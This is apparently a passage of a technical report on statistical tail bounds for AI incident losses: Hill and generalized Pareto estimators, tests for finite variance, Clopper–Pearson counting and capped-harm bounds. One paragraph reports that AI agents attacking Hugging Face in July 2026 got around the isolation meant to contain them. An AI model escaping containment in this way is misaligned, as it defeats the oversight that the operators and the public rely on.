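Another approach is to derive the tail from the way AI systems fail. In Perrier's toy model of threshold crossings, losses begin when a randomly varying property c, such as a system's computing resources or the strength of attacks on it, passes a critical value c*. Perrier argues that for very large losses y,

P(loss > y) = P(c ≥ c* + η(y)),

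where the margin η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. If so, the probability of an extreme loss would be nearly the same as the probability of crossing the threshold at all.

The worked example does not satisfy this condition because a larger loss requires a larger margin, c − c*. If the loss is proportional to this margin, its tail has the same shape as the tail of c, so the loss is light-tailed if c is Gaussian and heavy-tailed only if c is also heavy-tailed.

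Perrier also considers losses that are greatest just beyond the threshold, which can give the model a heavy tail even if c is light-tailed. Suppose the loss is proportional to 1/(c − c*)^r. The loss then exceeds y only if c lies within a distance proportional to y^(−1/r) beyond c*. If c has a positive density there, the probability of this is also proportional to y^(−1/r), a power law with index 1/r, so the variance is infinite if r is at least 1/2. But this result assumes that losses have no upper limit near the threshold, and the paper has no data to support that assumption.

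Runaway errors are a more familiar mechanism. McLemore and Mihov cite Knight Capital, whose trading algorithm lost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour, as an example of how quickly a small error in an automated system can grow. Suppose the damage starts at 1 unit and grows exponentially at rate g until someone stops it, and that the chance of stopping it in any short period is constant, at rate s. The probability that the error lasts longer than a time T is e^(−sT), and the damage reaches t at time (ln t)/g. Therefore

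P(X > t) = t^(−s/g).

This is a Pareto distribution with tail index s/g, even though none of the model's inputs are heavy-tailed. If the damage doubles every hour and people take an hour on average to stop it, the index is 1.4 and the variance is infinite. If they take 20 minutes on average, the index is 4.3. At that growth rate, the variance is finite only if the average time to stop the damage is below about 43 minutes.

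The argument depends on damage growing exponentially, which is plausible for a computer worm or for agents that recruit other agents. Other errors might cause damage at a steady rate, such as a faulty program that keeps placing the same bad trades. In that case, the same assumption about stopping gives an exponential tail, which is not heavy.

### Ceilings on losses

A ceiling on losses makes their variance finite, but this helps little in practice if the ceiling is very high. Trout and colleagues put US losses from COVID-19 at roughly $20 trillion. Suppose no AI incident could cost more than that, and that losses below the ceiling follow a Pareto distribution with index 1.5 and a minimum of $1 million. The variance is then about 18,000 (in squared millions of dollars), and Cantelli's inequality implies that the probability of a loss above $1 billion is at most 1 in 57 per incident. The true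 probability is 1 in 32,000, so the bound, though valid, would give a regulator little basis for approving a system.

Insurance contracts have much lower ceilings. In the contracts that Xu and colleagues model, the insurer pays at most 80% of the value of the assets at risk, or $5,000 if that is higher. With a tail index of 1.5 and a limit of 100 units per incident, an insurer would pay 93% of the average loss, and the variance of its payments would be only 29. A bound based on the mean and variance therefore works for the insurer. But customers and the public bear the rest of the loss, and the thresholds in SB 53 apply to the whole harm. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

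Containment can reduce the harm itself. Xu and colleagues tested one form of it on 1,000 recorded attempts by AI agents to fix software. A rule sent an attempt for human review when the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review. This reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100, with 19% of attempts sent for review. The dollar values came from fixed rules, not observed losses, and the worst 5% is far from the extreme tail.

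A firm limit on what an agent can do, such as a spending cap, would guarantee a maximum loss as long as it held. But containment can fail, as it did when the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found a way around the isolation OpenAI intended for them. If losses would have infinite variance without containment, they still have infinite variance under containment that can fail, even if it rarely does.

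A crash involving one driverless car can injure only the people in and around a few vehicles, so the variance in injuries per crash is finite. Ordinary crashes are also common enough for a large operator to estimate its rate of injuries per mile. However, a faulty software update could affect every car in the fleet at once, like a flaw shared by all copies of a model, so the relevant sample size for that risk is the number of updates rather than miles. If an operator has installed 100 updates without a fleet-wide failure, and each had the same independent chance of causing one, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that this chance is at most about 3% per update.

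## How much data does it take to tell whether the variance is finite?

It takes about 27,000 losses to distinguish a power law with a tail index of 2.5 (finite variance) from one with an index of 2 (infinite variance). This figure depends on the assumption that the power law continues beyond the largest recorded loss. Without some such assumption, no amount of data is enough, because an extremely rare type of loss can make the variance infinite and still be absent from the sample.

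### Estimating the shape of the tail

The variance is finite if the shape parameter ξ is below 1/2 and infinite if it is above. The usual estimators of ξ use only exceedances, the losses above some high threshold u.

The Hill estimator averages the logarithms of the k exceedances after dividing each by the threshold:

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ ln(Xᵢ/u).

This works because, for a power law, the probability that ln(X/u) is more than y is e^(−αy), so ln(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, which is ξ. Suppose the five largest losses are 20, 12, 8, 6 and 5 units. With u = 5, the four logarithms are 1.39, 0.88, 0.47 and 0.18. Their average is 0.73, which suggests a tail index of 1.4 and an infinite variance.

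The standard error of the estimate is about ξ/√k, or 0.36 here, so four exceedances are too few to tell whether the variance is finite. Adding 10 units to every loss in the example would also lower the estimate from 0.73 to 0.33, even though adding a constant doesn't change the tail index.

Tails that are not exact power laws also cause errors. The Hill estimate is always positive, so it suggests a power law even when there isn't one. For an exponential distribution, whose true ξ is 0, the top 5% of losses give an average estimate of about 0.26. The dangerous error is to mistake an infinite variance for a finite one. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulated a distribution with a tail index of 1.95, whose variance is infinite, and found no choice of k that gave the right index. Even the far tail gave 2.07, which would imply a finite variance.

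The generalized Pareto distribution is more flexible. It describes the excess over the threshold by

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s sets the scale. A positive ξ gives a power law, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail with an upper limit. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, cite the theorem that justifies this model: for a large class of distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows this formula. The analyst subtracts u from each exceedance and finds the ξ and s that make the recorded excesses most probable. Fixed costs no longer matter, since they cancel in the subtraction. But the standard error is (1 + ξ)/√k, three times that of the Hill estimator when ξ is 1/2.

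### Two graphical checks

The mean excess M(u) is the average amount by which losses above u exceed u. For the generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below 1, M(u) is linear in u with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The slope reaches 1 at ξ = 1/2, where the variance becomes infinite, so a steeper line suggests an infinite variance. In the running example, losses above 100 units exceed 100 by an average of 50 units if the tail index is 3, and 200 units if it is 1.5.

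To draw the plot, the analyst uses each recorded loss in turn as the threshold. The points on the right matter most, but they are the least reliable because they are averages of very few losses. Ghosh and Resnick prove that the plot approaches the expected line as the sample grows if ξ is between 0 and 1. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite and the plot approaches a random curve that differs from sample to sample. They also warn that there is no proof that a slope fitted to the plot is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true slope as the data grow.

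This check can also give the wrong answer for a wide lognormal. In the earlier example, where the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 3, the slope is about 3.7 at the level that 1% of losses exceed. An analyst would conclude that ξ = 0.79 and the variance is infinite, although every moment of a lognormal is finite.

The other check is the ratio of the largest squared loss to the sum of the squared losses. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that a sample's variance is always finite, so the only sign that the true variance is infinite is that the sample variance fails to settle. If the true variance is finite, the ratio falls towards zero as the sample grows. For a power law with an index below 2, the largest square remains a substantial share of the sum however large the sample becomes. With an index of 1.5, the sum is on average only about four times the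 largest square.

The running example gives these typical values:

| | Tail index 3 | Tail index 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape parameter ξ | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Slope of the mean-excess plot | 0.5 | 2 |
| Largest square as a share of the sum, 1,000 losses | about 5% | about a third |
| Largest square as a share of the sum, 1 million losses | about 0.4% | about a third |

The ratio falls slowly near the boundary. With a tail index of 2.5, halving the ratio takes 32 times as many losses. The ratio also depends heavily on single events. In the earlier example of a rare failure that causes a loss of 1,000 units, a test of 100,000 queries gives a ratio of about 0.1% if it misses the failure and 91% if it includes the failure once. The variance is finite and the same in both cases.

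### Where does the tail begin?

All the methods based on exceedances require a threshold. Guesmia, Necir and Meraghni (2025) describe the trade-off in *Nelson-Aalen kernel estimator to the tail index of right censored Pareto-type data*. A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that don't follow the power law, while a high one leaves too few losses for a precise estimate. In their calculations for samples of 1,000, the best number of exceedances ranged from 35 to 485, depending on the version of the estimator and on the distribution, which an analyst with real data does not know. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) calls the choice a pervasive challenge and notes that guarantees for finite samples are much scarcer than results about the limit of infinite data.

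Guesmia and colleagues also deal with incomplete records, such as those of an insurer that may know only that a loss was at least as large as the policy limit. If the full size is unknown for 40% of the exceedances, the variance of a standard estimator of ξ triples, so the analyst needs three times as many exceedances for the same precision. The method requires the full size of more than half of the largest losses and assumes that the limits are independent of the losses.

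### The decisive calculation

Suppose the true shape is 0.4, so the variance is finite, and an evaluator wants to rule out ξ = 0.5 with a generalized Pareto fit. At a one-sided 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors below 0.5. The evaluator also wants an 80% chance of success. In 80% of samples, the estimate is less than 0.4 plus 0.842 standard errors. The two conditions meet when

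0.5 − 1.645 × 1.5/√k = 0.4 + 0.842 × 1.4/√k,

so √k is about 36.5 and k is about 1,330 exceedances. If the top 5% of losses count as exceedances, the evaluator needs about 27,000 losses.

The same calculation for other values of the shape parameter ξ gives the following numbers. When ξ is above 1/2, the aim is instead to rule out a finite variance.

| True shape ξ | Tail index | Exceedances needed | Losses needed |
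| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 2.2 | 5,400 | 109,000 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 1,330 | 27,000 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 460 | 9,300 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 540 | 11,000 |
| 1.54 | 0.65 | 20 | 400 |

Tails as heavy as those reported for cyber losses are therefore fairly easy to recognise, but tails near the boundary between finite and infinite variance are very hard to classify.

The roughly 1,500 incidents in MIT's tracker would supply only 75 exceedances, even if each had a known dollar value. With that many, an evaluator has a 13% chance of ruling out an infinite variance when the true shape is 0.4, and a 22% chance when it is 1/3 (a tail index of 3). The Hill estimator would need only about 130 exceedances for a true shape of 0.4, but only if the tail follows an exact power law above the threshold.

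### Three false results from one benchmark

The formulas above assume that the model fits and that the analyst chose the threshold without looking at the answer. Zhou shows what can happen otherwise. The study asked whether two language models with similar average toxicity, and similar toxicity in their worst cases, could still have different tail shapes. Before comparing two models, Zhou's protocol requires five checks:

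- Their mean scores are practically the same.
- Their CVaR at level 10% is practically the same.
- Each has at least 500 exceedances.
- The generalized Pareto distribution fits the exceedances of both.
- Neither fitted shape changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

The shapes must then differ by more than 0.1, and their 95% confidence intervals must not overlap. Zhou fixed these rules before the main runs, which produced 30,000 toxicity scores for each of four models.

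In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the tail's shape parameter from 0.69 to 0.97. The goodness-of-fit check passed, but each estimate used only 100 exceedances. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 0.26, so the small sample explains the apparent increase of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the shape parameters were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

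The bounded scale caused the second error. Apparent shapes of 0.9 to 1.2 became about 0 after a logit transform. The error showed up in the goodness-of-fit check, because the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit the original scores of three of the four models. For one model, the estimated shape was 1.2 from the top 5% of original scores and −1.0 from the top 1%. The distribution did fit the top 1% of transformed scores for all four models, but each of these estimates uses only 300 exceedances, fewer than the protocol's minimum.

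When Zhou used the top 3% of transformed scores, two models seemed to differ by 0.14, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. No pair of models passed this test at the other four thresholds. An analyst who used only the top 3% would therefore have reported a difference that fails the stability check.

None of the six pairs of models passed every check. This is weak evidence that tail shapes are the same, because only one pair was similar enough in mean and CVaR to compare. Their tail shapes differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.1. In simulations with a true difference of exactly 0.1, the rule for comparing shapes detected it at most about 46% of the time. Zhou has not yet shown that the protocol can confirm a real difference in data from language models.

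The results cover toxicity scores on one set of prompts. Zhou also tried a score with no upper limit, based on how low a probability another model assigned to each reply, but the generalized Pareto distribution didn't fit the scores for any of the models. Neither score measures losses, and the logit remedy doesn't work for losses. Near the top of the scale, the logit behaves like a logarithm, and the logarithm of any Pareto loss is exponential. An analyst who took logarithms of dollar losses would therefore find ξ = 0 whether the tail index was 3 or 1.5.

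### Why no test can certify a finite variance

Suppose a test uses n losses to determine whether to certify that the variance is finite. For every distribution with infinite variance, the probability of a false certification must be at most 5%.

The mixture argument behind Bahadur and Savage's theorem about the mean applies here too. Suppose a system has a finite variance and, with probability ε, we replace its usual loss with a Pareto loss of index 1.5. The changed system has infinite variance, so the test certifies it at most 5% of the time. If ε is small enough, samples from the two systems are almost always identical, so the test cannot certify the original system more than 5% of the time either.

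So the test is no better than ignoring the data and certifying one system in 20 at random. If each sample has a million losses and ε is one in a trillion, only one sample in a million would contain a replacement.

Likewise, no test can prove that the variance is infinite. If losses have a tail index of 1.5, a ceiling of a million units makes the variance finite, but only about one in 100,000 samples of 10,000 losses would contain a loss that reaches the ceiling.

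*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) shows that a test can tell two sets of distributions apart better than random guessing only if the sets, including mixtures within each set, are a positive distance apart. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Samples from finite-variance and infinite-variance distributions can be arbitrarily close by this measure.

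This result does not apply to the calculation of 27,000 losses, which assumes that one power law describes the whole tail. That assumption rules out a separate, rarer type of loss with a heavier tail.

### Formal tests of infinite moments

Trapani (2016), in *Testing for (In)Finite Moments*, proposes a test that does not require a choice of threshold. Its starting hypothesis is that the moment is infinite, so a rejection is evidence that the moment is finite. For the variance, the procedure is:

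1. Divide the average squared loss by the square of the average loss, and multiply by 2/π, so that Gaussian data with mean zero would give 1. Call the result v.
2. Draw about n^0.8 random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution and multiply each by e^(v/2).
3. Count how many are below 1, and separately how many are below −1. If v is very large, the numbers are so spread out that both shares are close to one half.
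4. Reject an infinite variance if the shares are too far from one half.

The test assumes that the tail is approximately a power law. Trapani simulated samples of 1,000 power-law observations and tested whether the fourth moment was finite. The test correctly rejected an infinite moment in 63% of samples with a tail index of 5, and wrongly rejected one in about 7% of samples with an index of 4. For a test of the variance, the corresponding indices are 2.5 and 2, because squaring a loss halves its tail index. So the test seems to need far less data than a generalized Pareto fit.

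Its advantage comes from using the size of the sample moment as evidence about the tail, which can be misleading. Trapani warns that the test relies on the magnitude of a sample moment, not its actual behaviour at infinity. With 1,000 losses, the test usually rejects an infinite variance if v is below about 4. In the running example, the tail index is 3 and v is about 0.85, so the test correctly rejects an infinite variance. But with an index of 1.5, the variance is infinite and a typical sample has v of about 3.7, so an analyst who applied the test to the raw losses would often wrongly conclude that the variance is finite.

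Very small samples make this worse. *Modified Greenwood statistic and its application for statistical testing* (2024) reports that with ten observations, Trapani's test rejected an infinite variance for every shape tried, including those whose variance is infinite. Another drawback is that the second step uses random numbers, so two researchers with the same data can reach different conclusions, as Degiannakis et al. (2022) point out in *Superkurtosis*.

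In *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality*, Sasaki and Wang (2020) start from the opposite hypothesis, that the moment is finite. They take the k largest values, subtract the smallest of these from each, and divide by the range. The result doesn't depend on the units, and extreme value theory gives its approximate distribution for each ξ. They then use a likelihood ratio to test whether the data favour an infinite moment. They considered reversing the hypotheses but expected difficulties, because their test uses errors from an estimated economic model, and an infinite moment could make that estimate unreliable. Directly recorded losses would avoid this problem.

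Fedotenkov's *A Note on the Bootstrap Method* (2014) examines another test whose null hypothesis is that a moment is finite. It compares the average of the whole sample with averages of small random subsamples. If the moment is infinite, the few largest values dominate the full average, and most subsamples have much smaller averages because they don't include those values. On samples of 200 from a lognormal, whose moments are all finite, the test wrongly rejected a finite second moment in 0.2% of cases and a finite fourth moment in 6.5%. Fedotenkov proves that, for any sufficiently large sample, the test rejects a finite moment once the order is high enough, even if all moments are finite.

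The choice of starting hypothesis matters most when data are scarce, because a test with little data rarely rejects anything. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) applied Trapani's test to productivity data by country and year, and almost never rejected an infinite variance. This does not show that the variance was infinite. With the same small sample, a developer who starts by assuming a finite variance and a critic who starts by assuming an infinite one could both fail to reject their hypotheses.

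### What an evaluator can say

An evaluator can say that the recorded tail is consistent with a finite variance if the confidence interval for ξ lies wholly below 1/2, the fit is good, and the estimate is stable across thresholds. To claim that the variance is finite, the evaluator must also assume that larger losses follow the same pattern. With 27,000 losses and a tail index of 2.5, the largest recorded loss is typically about 60 units. The SB 53 threshold in the running example is 1,000 units, so the data contain no direct evidence about losses that large.

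If the interval lies wholly above 1/2, the evaluator cannot prove that the variance is infinite, because the losses might have a ceiling or follow a wide lognormal distribution. But in both cases the sample variance can be far below the true variance, so the evaluator has good reason not to rely on a plug-in bound. A diagnosis of a heavy tail is therefore more useful in practice than a diagnosis of finite variance, because the decision it supports doesn't depend on how the tail behaves beyond the data.

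With 75 exceedances, the confidence interval will probably include 1/2. For example, an estimate of 0.4 would have a 90% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.67, which corresponds to a tail index between 1.5 and 7.5. An evaluator could not tell from that result whether the variance is finite.

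## Which bounds remain when the variance may be infinite?

The safest bound comes from counting how many recorded losses exceeded the threshold. It holds for any tail, but with n recorded losses it never falls below about 3/n. To get a lower figure, an analyst has to assume something the data cannot confirm, such as the value of a lower moment, a ceiling on harm, or a power law that continues beyond the largest recorded loss.

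### Counting exceedances

Whether a loss exceeds t is a yes-or-no outcome, like whether an output is harmful, so the same limit applies. If none of n independent losses exceeded t, the probability of a loss above t is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, even if the variance of the losses is infinite.

If x of the losses did exceed t, the analyst can use a limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the value p̄ that solves

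Σ_{k=0}^{x} C(n, k) p̄^k (1 − p̄)^(n−k) = 0.05,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k losses out of n. At this tail probability, a count of x or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For large n the limits are:

| Exceedances among n losses | 95% upper limit on the tail probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n |
| 10 | 17.0/n |

In a record of 10,000 incidents from the Pareto distribution with index 1.5, about ten exceed 100 units. If exactly ten do, the limit is 17 in 10,000, while the true probability is 10 in 10,000. At 1,000 units, 73% of such records contain no exceedance. The limit is then 1 in 3,300, about ten times the true probability, and it is the same for every higher threshold. To show that the probability is at most one in a million, a developer would need three million incidents without an exceedance.

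This floor is three times the 1/(N + 1) in Saw, Yang and Mo's inequality. It is higher because the counting limit is right in 95% of samples, while their probability is an average over samples. The limit of 3/n holds even if the analyst sets the threshold at the largest recorded loss after looking at the data. Counting also handles SB 53's two kinds of harm without loosening the limit, because the analyst can count the incidents that exceed either threshold.

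The method still requires losses sampled independently from the distribution the system will face in use. It also does not account for how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so it does not bound the mean or CVaR.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply Clopper–Pearson limits to the probability that a model answers one fixed query harmfully. They use two-sided intervals with a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so n answers, none of them harmful, give an upper limit of 3.7/n. They compared methods on a budget of 1,000 generated tokens (words or parts of words), enough for only a few dozen answers. For a query to a small Llama model about robbing a bank, the upper limit was typically about 10%, and the lower limit was zero because none of the sampled answers was harmful.

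Nazeri and colleagues contribute a better lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. A model's possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. The method explores the tree selectively and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the sum is a lower bound that needs no confidence level, provided that the judge labels answers correctly and a harmful answer stays harmful as it gets longer.

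The search compares the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then follows branches whose activations resemble the harmful ones. If this comparison guided the search poorly, the lower bound would be smaller but still valid. For the bank query, the highest lower bound was 1.3 in a million.

A regulator who allows one harmful answer in a million to that query could reject the model on this evidence. Approving a model requires an upper bound, and the one here is about 75,000 times the lower bound. The search for harmful branches does not reduce it.

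### Moments below the second

When the variance is infinite, lower moments may still be finite. Applying Markov's inequality to X^p gives

P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X^p]/t^p

for every p above 0. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 unit, E[X^p] is α/(α − p) if p is below the tail index α. With α = 1.5 and p = 1.25, the moment is 6, and the bound at 1,000 units is 6/1,000^1.25, or about 1 in 940. The true probability is 1 in 32,000. Using the mean alone (p = 1) gives 1 in 333.

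A higher order p makes the bound fall faster as t rises, but the moment itself grows without limit as p approaches α. For the Pareto loss, the best order is α − 1/ln t, which gives a bound e·α·ln t times the true probability. That is 28 times at 1,000 units and 56 times at a million. Cantelli's bound for the version with index 3 is 750 times the true probability at 1,000 units. So the right lower moment can give a proportionally tighter bound than a finite variance does for a lighter tail.

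The method works even when the mean is infinite. For a tail index of 0.65, within the range reported for cyber losses, the average of √X is 4.3. This bounds the probability of a loss above 1,000 units at about 1 in 7, while the true probability is 1 in 89.

But the analyst has to know the moment, which is the average of X^p. Bahadur and Savage's argument applies to X^p as well as X, so no sample can give an upper limit for that average. Sample estimates also tend to be too low. With a tail index of 1.5, losses above 100 units account for 32% of the moment of order 1.25, but a sample of 1,000 losses contains only about one that large.

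An assumed limit on a lower moment also makes it possible to estimate the mean. Suppose E[X^p] is at most u for some p between 1 and 2. The analyst replaces all losses above a level B with zero and averages the result. This omits at most u/B^(p−1) from the mean, and the remaining losses have a second moment of at most uB^(2−p). Raising B reduces the omission but increases the noise. When the two balance, the error is at most

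C·u^(1/p)·(ln(1/δ)/n)^(1−1/p)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant below 3. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi published this rate in 2013, for truncated averages and for median-of-means.

With p = 1.25, u = 6 and 10,000 losses, B is about 2,800 units and the error at 95% confidence is at most 2.3 units. The upper limit on the mean would typically be about 5.2 units when the true mean is 3. Halving the error would take 32 times as much data, whereas four times as much is enough when the variance is finite.

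### Capping the harm

A liability cap or an insurance policy limit replaces the harm X with min(X, M), which cannot exceed M. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, published in 2009, then gives an upper limit on the mean of the capped harm. If m and s² are the mean and variance of n independent capped losses, the true mean is at most

m + s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7M ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The second term is the usual sampling error. The third covers losses that the sample may have missed, and it is proportional to the cap.

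For 10,000 Pareto losses with index 1.5 and a cap of 1,000 units, a typical limit is 2.9 + 0.3 + 0.9, or 4.1 units. This is useful because the true mean of the capped loss is 2.9. With a cap of a million units, the third term alone would be about 860.

The third term dominates when harm is rare and potentially large. Suppose a developer records a million events with no harm and sets M at $1 billion. The sample mean and variance are both zero, but at 95% confidence the upper limit on mean harm is still about $8,600 per event. For a system that handles a billion events a day, this limit allows expected harm of up to $8.6 trillion a day.

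Counting harmful events gives a tighter bound here. If a million events cause no harm, then with 95% confidence the probability that an event causes harm is at most 3 in a million, so the mean of the capped harm is at most $3,000. No method that is right 95% of the time can give a smaller upper bound from this record. If each event had a 3-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion of harm, the mean would be $3,000, and a million events would still pass without harm about 5% of the time.

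A cap also makes the variance finite, but this adds nothing by itself. Since X² is at most MX, the variance of a capped harm with mean μ is at most μ(M − μ). Putting this limit into Cantelli's inequality at t = M gives

μ(M − μ)/(μ(M − μ) + (M − μ)²) = μ/M,

which is Markov's bound. At thresholds below M, the result is worse than Markov's. A two-moment bound improves on the mean only if the analyst knows that the variance is well below the largest value the cap permits.

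To bound the tail probability, the analyst can set the cap at the threshold t. The capped harm min(X, t) equals t exactly when X is at least t, so capping leaves the tail probability unchanged, however large the real losses are. For the Pareto loss with index 1.5 and t = 1,000, the capped harm has a mean of 2.9 and a variance of 115. Cantelli's inequality then gives a bound of 1 in 8,700, less than four times the true probability. At higher thresholds the ratio stays close to four.

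So a two-moment bound can be valid and fairly tight for a loss with infinite variance if the mean and variance of the capped harm are known. If they must be estimated, a loss of size t with probability just under 3/n could easily be missing from the sample, yet it would add nearly 3t²/n to the mean of the squared capped harm. Any confidence limit on that mean has to allow for this, so dividing the limit by t² gives a probability bound of about 3/n again.

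### Assumptions about shape

The worst case for Cantelli's inequality puts all the large losses at one point. Real loss distributions are usually smoother, and are often assumed to be unimodal, with a density that rises to a single peak and then falls.

*On a Gauss inequality for the unimodal distributions* (Vysočanskiĭ and Petunin, 1982) bounds the probability that a unimodal variable is far from any fixed point. If θ² is the average squared distance from that point, the variable is at least kθ away with probability at most 4/(9k²) for every k ≥ 2, compared with 1/k² from Chebyshev's inequality. The bound is smaller because probability in the tail must be spread out when the distribution is unimodal. In the worst case, some probability sits at the peak and the rest is spread evenly from the peak to a point 1.5 times as far away as the threshold, so only a third of the spread-out part lies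 beyond the threshold.

Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derive a one-sided version with the same shift that proves Cantelli's inequality:

P(X ≥ μ + λ) ≤ (4/9)·σ²/(σ² + λ²), if λ² ≥ 5σ²/3.

For the Pareto loss with index 3, this lowers the bound at 1,000 units from 1 in 1.3 million to 1 in 3 million. The true probability is still about 330 times lower. With index 1.5, the formula gives no bound because it depends on the variance, which is infinite.

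Mercadier and Strobel checked the bound against daily returns of 1,748 companies. In almost 11 million rolling windows of 60 days, the loss that was exceeded on 1% of days was never more than the bound of 6.6 standard deviations. The test is undemanding because the standard deviation came from the same 60 days, and no set of 60 numbers can include one that lies more than 7.6 sample standard deviations from their mean.

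A failure mode can easily make harm bimodal. In the earlier example, ordinary losses are 10 units and a rare failure causes a loss of 1,000 units with probability 10⁻⁵. The true variance is about 11, so the one-sided inequality would give a bound of 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, about half the true probability. Cantelli's inequality remains valid in this case.

Other shape assumptions do not need a variance. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume only that the density is convex beyond some level a, so that it falls more and more slowly and has no bumps. Pareto, lognormal and Gaussian densities are all convex far enough out. The analyst estimates the probability of exceeding a, along with the density and its slope at a, where data are plentiful. An optimization then finds the worst convex tail that fits these estimates.

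The tail that maximises the probability of exceeding a high threshold is extremely heavy. Its density first falls in a straight line from its value at a, and the remaining probability spreads thinly towards infinity. With a Pareto loss of index 1.5 and a = 10 units, the straight part uses up 30% of the probability beyond a, and the other 70% can lie arbitrarily far out. The bound is therefore 2.2% at both 1,000 and a million units. Lam and Mottet prove that the worst-case mean is infinite, so assuming convexity does not avoid Bahadur and Savage's theorem.

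Convexity is more helpful when the quantity being bounded has an upper limit. One example is a reinsurance contract on Danish fire losses that pays the part of a loss above 50 million kroner, up to 150 million. Only seven of the 2,156 recorded losses were above 50 million, which is too few for a reliable fit, but the worst-case payment is finite because the contract caps it.

Mottet and Lam (2017), in *On Optimization over Tail Distributions*, combine shape with limits on moments. If the analyst estimates all the limits with joint 95% confidence, the resulting bound also holds with 95% confidence. They tested the method on 500 simulated losses. The figures below are the bound divided by the true probability:

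| True probability | No shape assumption | Decreasing density | Convex density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 19.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

Most of the gain comes from assuming that the density decreases. But these results overstate how well the method would work in practice. Each entry uses the combination of constraints that came closest to the truth, and an analyst with real data would not know which combination that was. The simulated losses were also light-tailed, and the best bounds at the rarest levels used second and third moments, which do not exist when the tail index is 1.5.

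When only the mean is known, assuming a decreasing density halves Markov's bound, and assuming a convex density reduces it to 4/9 of its original value. The Pareto density starts at 1 unit, so the analyst can apply these bounds to the part of the loss above 1 unit, which has a mean of 2. For a decreasing density, the probability of a loss of at least 1,000 units is then at most about 1 in 1,000. Both bounds still fall only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the loss threshold.

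Knowing that the variance is infinite does not help either. Mottet and Lam show, for example, that adding this condition to a limit on the mean does not change the worst-case contribution of large losses. The condition excludes almost nothing, because even a tiny probability of enormous losses can make the variance infinite.

### Fitting the tail and allowing for error

A stronger assumption gives much lower bounds at high thresholds. Deo assumes that the tail follows a power law, fits it, and takes the worst case over distributions near the fit. The steps for heavy-tailed losses are:

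1. Choose a moderately high level that the data can still support, such as the one that 5% of losses exceed.
2. Estimate the tail index from the losses above that level, with the Hill estimator.
3. Keep the recorded losses below the level, and replace those above it with the fitted power law.
4. Find the highest CVaR over all distributions within a divergence δ of this reference.

The divergence is the average of e^(r−1) − r, where r is again the ratio of new to old probability. If a distribution had a lower tail index than the reference, r would grow like a power of the loss, and the average of e^(r−1) would be infinite. Unlike a chi-squared ball, the set therefore contains no power laws heavier than the reference, and it avoids the inflation that Wasserstein balls cause at extreme levels.

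Deo proves that, as the sample grows and β shrinks with it, the logarithm of the worst-case CVaR divided by the logarithm of the true CVaR tends to 1. This holds for a range of radii and starting levels, so the analyst does not need to tune them precisely. But the guarantee is weak in practice. With index 1.5, the true CVaR at one in a million is 30,000 units. An estimate of 10,000 units would be a third of the true value, yet the ratio of the logarithms would be 0.89.

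Suppose there are 1,000 losses with index 1.5, the 50 largest determine the fit, and δ is 0.1, one of the values in Deo's experiments. At the level that the fitted law exceeds once in a million losses, the set includes distributions with a probability up to about 12.5 times higher. If the Hill estimate of ξ is one standard error too low, the true probability there is about 4.6 times the fitted one. The set covers errors of up to about 1.65 standard errors, which is enough in roughly 95% of samples. At the one-in-a-billion level, it covers about 1.2 standard errors, which is enough in about 88% of samples. This calculation assumes an exact power law above the starting level, and the theory does not guarantee any particular coverage.

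Deo's simulations gave similar figures. With 500 losses and a tail index of 3.4, the worst-case CVaR was at least as high as the true CVaR in over 95% of runs. When 10% of the losses came from a lognormal distribution instead, that share fell to between 87% and 93%, compared with 60% to 70% for an order-1 Wasserstein ball. A tail index of 3.4 implies a finite variance, so these runs do not test the infinite-variance case.

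Deo tested the method on real data, the Danish fire losses, by computing the worst-case CVaR at a level of 3% in each of 30 windows of 200 consecutive losses and comparing it with the CVaR of the whole record. In 26 windows, the worst-case CVaR was at least as high as the whole-record value and lower than the chi-squared bound. In the other four it was too low, though by much less than the estimate from a Gaussian fit. Neighbouring windows share 140 of their 200 losses, so the 30 results are far from independent. The 3% level is also only moderately extreme, since about six losses in each window lie beyond it.

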